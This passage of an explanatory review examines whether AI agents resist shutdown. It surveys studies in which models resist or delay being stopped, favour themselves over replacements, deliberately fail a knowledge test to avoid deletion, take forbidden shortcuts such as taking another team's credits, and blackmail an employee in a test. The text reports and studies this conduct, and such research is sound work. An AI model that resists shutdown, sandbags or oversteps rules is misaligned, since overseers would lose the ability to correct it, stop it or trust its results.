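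### Agents with several goals

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve all of them taken together. An agent may want both to finish its task and to respect people's preferences. To predict that it will resist shutdown, we need to know its goals and how much weight each carries.

In the worked example, the agent's choice depends on how much weight it gives to obedience relative to the task. With the poor replacement, resisting is worth 0.8 and accepting is worth 0.2. If the agent also cares about doing what people ask, and disobeying them lowers the value of resisting by 0.7, resisting is worth only 0.1 and the agent accepts, even though staying on is still the best way to finish the task. If disobeying lowers the value by only 0.5, resisting is worth 0.3 and the agent still resists.

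Omohundro could reply that a goal such as respect for people's wishes is what he meant by something that counteracts a drive. Having several goals doesn't by itself weaken the case for survival, because an agent with ten unfinished tasks has ten reasons to keep running. The case weakens if one of the agent's goals conflicts with resisting shutdown and carries enough weight. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's values, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents may still lean towards power on balance. This is a fair defence of survival as a default tendency, but it doesn't support a confident prediction about a system whose developers have worked to make it compliant. Thorstad's objection succeeds against predictions of that kind.

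Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down can change what an agent believes. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would do serious harm, and shut down to avoid that harm. This works for an agent that cares about the harm people are worried about. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't care about it, so it would learn from the request only that someone was about to unplug it.

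Designers could also try to remove the incentive directly, by making an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button postpones shutdown. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent will pass up the longer run about half the time, however many more coins it offers. Whether the lost performance is worth accepting depends on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown.

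## Do current AI systems try to preserve themselves?

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that can run commands on a computer, has one bug left to fix when someone tells it to stop, and it carries on. It may value its own survival, or it may only be trying to finish the job. It may have conflicting instructions, because the same person had told it to fix every bug and didn't say which instruction took priority. Or it may be imitating fiction, since the language models behind these agents learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many stories about machines that refuse to be shut down.

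Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the situation. An agent that resists only to finish its task should stop once the task is done or a capable replacement has taken over. If the resistance comes from conflicting instructions, clearer ones should end it. An agent with something like a survival instinct should resist even when it has no task left, and should resist deletion more than a pause. An agent that imitates fiction should do the same, because machines in stories behave that way. The best test of imitation is to train models on different stories and see whether their behaviour changes.

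### One replacement, judged from both sides

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because developers train models to say no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent decisions instead. They generated 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace one AI system with another. Each scenario lists both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the proposed replacement's average is higher by up to 5 percentage points. The model judges each scenario twice with the same scores, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the proposed replacement.

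Keeping the old system can be reasonable when the gain is small, since switching takes time and money, so neither answer counts as wrong. But a model's answer shouldn't depend on which role it has. If the newcomer scores 1 point higher, a biased model in the old system's role recommends against switching because 1 point isn't worth the disruption. In the newcomer's role, it recommends switching because the same point is a decisive advantage. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends itself in both roles.

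A model that chose every answer by coin toss would have a rate of 25 per cent, so a rate of that size doesn't by itself show bias. But such a model would vote against itself both times just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this was extremely rare.

Of the 23 models tested, 13 had rates above 40 per cent. The highest was 77.7 per cent, for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that answers without reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 61.3 per cent, three times the rate of GPT-5.1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5 per cent. That may reflect deference more than good judgement, because in a follow-up with real model names and published scores, it agreed to give way to nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

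The bias was strongest when the newcomer was less than 2 points better, and it shrank as the gap grew. Reasoning before answering also reduced it. Migliarini and colleagues then added sentences to the prompts for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with these self-preservation rates:

| Added to the prompt | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
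| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's starting rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so most of the changes in its column could be due to chance. The ordinary version's results are steadier. Its rate stayed at 32.1 per cent even when it was directly instructed to accept replacement. We would expect this from an instinct, but also from a model that follows instructions poorly.

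The experiment provides little evidence about instrumental survival, because the prompts gave the model no unfinished job that a replacement might do badly. The drop when the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old model fits Bostrom's point that an agent can accept a successor that shares its goals. But anyone playing the part of the old system would also object less to a new version of that system than to a competing one.

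Role-playing is a serious worry here, because the newcomer isn't running yet and has no existence to protect. To check which role was distorting the answers, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to compare the two systems as outsiders. Overall, the newcomer's answers stayed close to the outsider's, but the old system's answers differed in the most biased models, which suggests that the old system was resisting replacement. When the gap between the systems was small, however, the outsider version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mostly sided with the old system, so the newcomer's answers were the distorted ones. For that model, at least, part of the measured "self-preservation" rate comes from the newcomer promoting itself.

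### Agents that can act on the decision

Recommending an action is also very different from taking it. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated tools and tested them in 142 scenarios, each a multi-turn conversation in which a simulated person asks the agent to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent must report faults in its own dose checks, even though the report will get it decommissioned. Another language model rated how far the agent resisted, and a rule-based check of its recorded actions determined whether it had taken the necessary step.

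Agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 conversations across 15 models. In 70 per cent of those cases, the self-preserving step did not happen. Rates ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had some of the lowest rates, and neither acted covertly in any case.

Claude Haiku 5.5 is as recent but reached 61 per cent. In 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but handing it back could be sensible in a real hospital or office.

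The most useful results come from changing one feature of a scenario at a time. In twelve hand-written scenarios, agents resisted and the step did not happen in 24 per cent of conversations when they faced permanent deletion, compared with 12 per cent when they faced only a restricted mode. Cases where the agent cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of conversations, while cases where it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent.

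Arranging for the work to get done without the agent had the reverse effect. It halved the cases in which the agent cited the task but didn't change the number in which it cited its own fate. The instrumental account predicts this for an agent that is easy to replace. However, telling the agent that a better successor was available lowered blocked outcomes by only 5 points, which could be chance.

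AI agents also seem to protect themselves for reasons other than finishing a task. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a short knowledge test. When a high score would lead to the agent's replacement and deletion, it answered wrongly on purpose in 24 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. Unfinished work doesn't easily explain this, so the gap is some of the better evidence for an instinct-like tendency, or for a convincing imitation of one.

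Other comparisons are evidence against a survival instinct. When a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10 per cent of conversations, but this rose to 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a cost-cutting exercise, agents protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as themselves.

Many agents also recognized the situation as artificial. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning 95 per cent of the time that the conversation was probably a test, yet it still showed self-preservation in 29 per cent of conversations. However, a model that doesn't believe the threat may be playing along with it.

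### When breaking a rule helps the task

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models on seven computer tasks designed to look more like ordinary work, such as covering a budget shortfall or saving the results of a long computation before a planned shutdown. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks the rules. In the budget task, an agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without permission. Ten models did each task in eight versions, three times per version, for 1,680 runs.

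Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. When the shortcut was forbidden, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved procedure was available, and in 37 of 210 if that procedure could no longer finish the task.

In a separate comparison, agents were always allowed to use the shortcut, but it helped only in some runs. They used it in about 8 per cent of runs when it was useful and about half a per cent when it wasn't. Warning the agent that it faced permanent termination made almost no difference.

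This is good evidence that agents break rules to finish a task, and it doesn't support the instinct account. But many of the shortcuts protected a budget or a deadline, so the overall rate doesn't measure self-preservation. The weak effect of the termination warning also fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the threat of deletion doubled blocked outcomes. The difference may be that Zhang's agents were deciding their own fate, while most of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' agents had another job to do and an obvious way to do it.

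### Resistance or confusion?

Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* reports that some leading AI agents resisted shutdown in 2025 even when told to allow it. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda soon proposed a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The models had been told to solve a series of maths problems and to allow a shutdown that would interrupt them, but not which instruction took priority.

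In a similar set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84 per cent of 1,000 trials after a warning that it might have to shut down. It complied every time when the researchers told it exactly how to do so and that shutdown took priority over everything else. It still complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 trials each. All three also complied whenever the request came after they had finished the maths.

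An instinct should have appeared when the model faced being wiped, so these results count heavily against an instinct strong enough to override clear instructions. They count much less against the instrumental account. One commenter on the post argued that a model may well work out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, but care more about obeying a clear order. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the new wording made obedience outweigh the reason to keep running. Another commenter replied that wanting to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency to survive, and that the experiment shows only the former.

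Palisade's researchers have since agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete tasks, and say they never attributed it to a wish to survive. They still disagree with Google DeepMind's team about how easily clear wording solves the problem, because Palisade's own clarified instructions did not end resistance in every model. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than its own. Most users could not rely on a safeguard that depends on such small differences in phrasing.

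It can also be unclear who is giving the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of coding agents at work, then asked seven models to respond. The models could check whether a request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any set.

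When Fable 5 had no way to check whether a stop request was real, it carried on working in 23 per cent of trials on one set of tasks. This may partly reflect caution about fake requests rather than resistance to being stopped. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in data files, Fable 5 obeyed only 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored real requests, obeyed 26. Some reluctance to stop is useful, because an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage.

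Suspicion doesn't explain every refusal. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common stated reason for not complying in those sessions was that the task came first. On another set, Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because the budget was nearly spent, and it treated this as a reason to finish quickly. A preoccupation with the task explains these responses better than an instinct for self-preservation does, although a stated reason may not be the real cause.

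### Learning from stories about AI

In a 2025 Anthropic test, models working for a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an employee who was about to shut them down. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* argues that the scenario made harmful action the model's only way to protect its goal, and that the test may therefore have measured problem-solving more than self-preservation.

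Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Teaching Claude Why* that fiction contributed to Claude's misbehavior. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of chat, with almost no examples of a model using tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

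Researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The documents may have caused some of the drop, but a smaller experiment with stories alone also reduced misbehaviour.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of such text more directly by training small language models from scratch. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misbehaviour score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The score covers misbehaviour in general, so it doesn't measure how much self-preservation comes from stories.

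The imitation and instinct accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict much the same behaviour, including a stronger reaction to deletion. The imitation account does suggest a different remedy, which is to change the text a model is trained on. But it doesn't make the behaviour harmless, since an agent that blackmails someone while playing a character has still blackmailed them.

### How much this says about catastrophe

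Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He objects to the further conclusion that they will resist even when continuing to operate would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His main example is Palisade's study, which he considers the most comprehensive, and he gives four reasons why it is not enough to support that conclusion. It was a single study of a single task, and the task involved no serious harm. After the instructions were made clearer, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. When Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still, the models it tested stopped resisting.

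Newer studies weaken the objection that the evidence relies on one task and one model. Zhang and colleagues used 142 scenarios, and all 15 models showed some self-preservation when the decision was about giving up access or computing power. Some of the scenarios also involve serious simulated harm, as in the pharmacy with faulty dose checks. Agents blocked the necessary step less often when the person in charge prioritized the people at risk, which fits Thorstad's view that the reasons behind a request matter.

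The newer evidence mostly supports his view about clear instructions. The best models in Biyani and colleagues' study nearly always stopped when they could verify the request. One can reply that nobody can stage a real catastrophe to see what an agent does, so evidence from smaller cases is the only kind available in advance. That is a fair reason to take those cases seriously, but not to treat a failure rate in office tasks as the chance of a disaster. Palisade Research itself says that such experiments mostly show what a model can do under certain conditions, and reveal much less about when and why it does it.

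A stronger reply is that most of these tests start too late, after the request to stop has been made. Thorstad's own definition of a safe agent requires it both to stop when asked and not to prevent the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever asking would pass their test perfectly. The agents that deliberately failed Zhang and colleagues' knowledge test come closer to preventing the request, because a low score meant that nobody would replace them.
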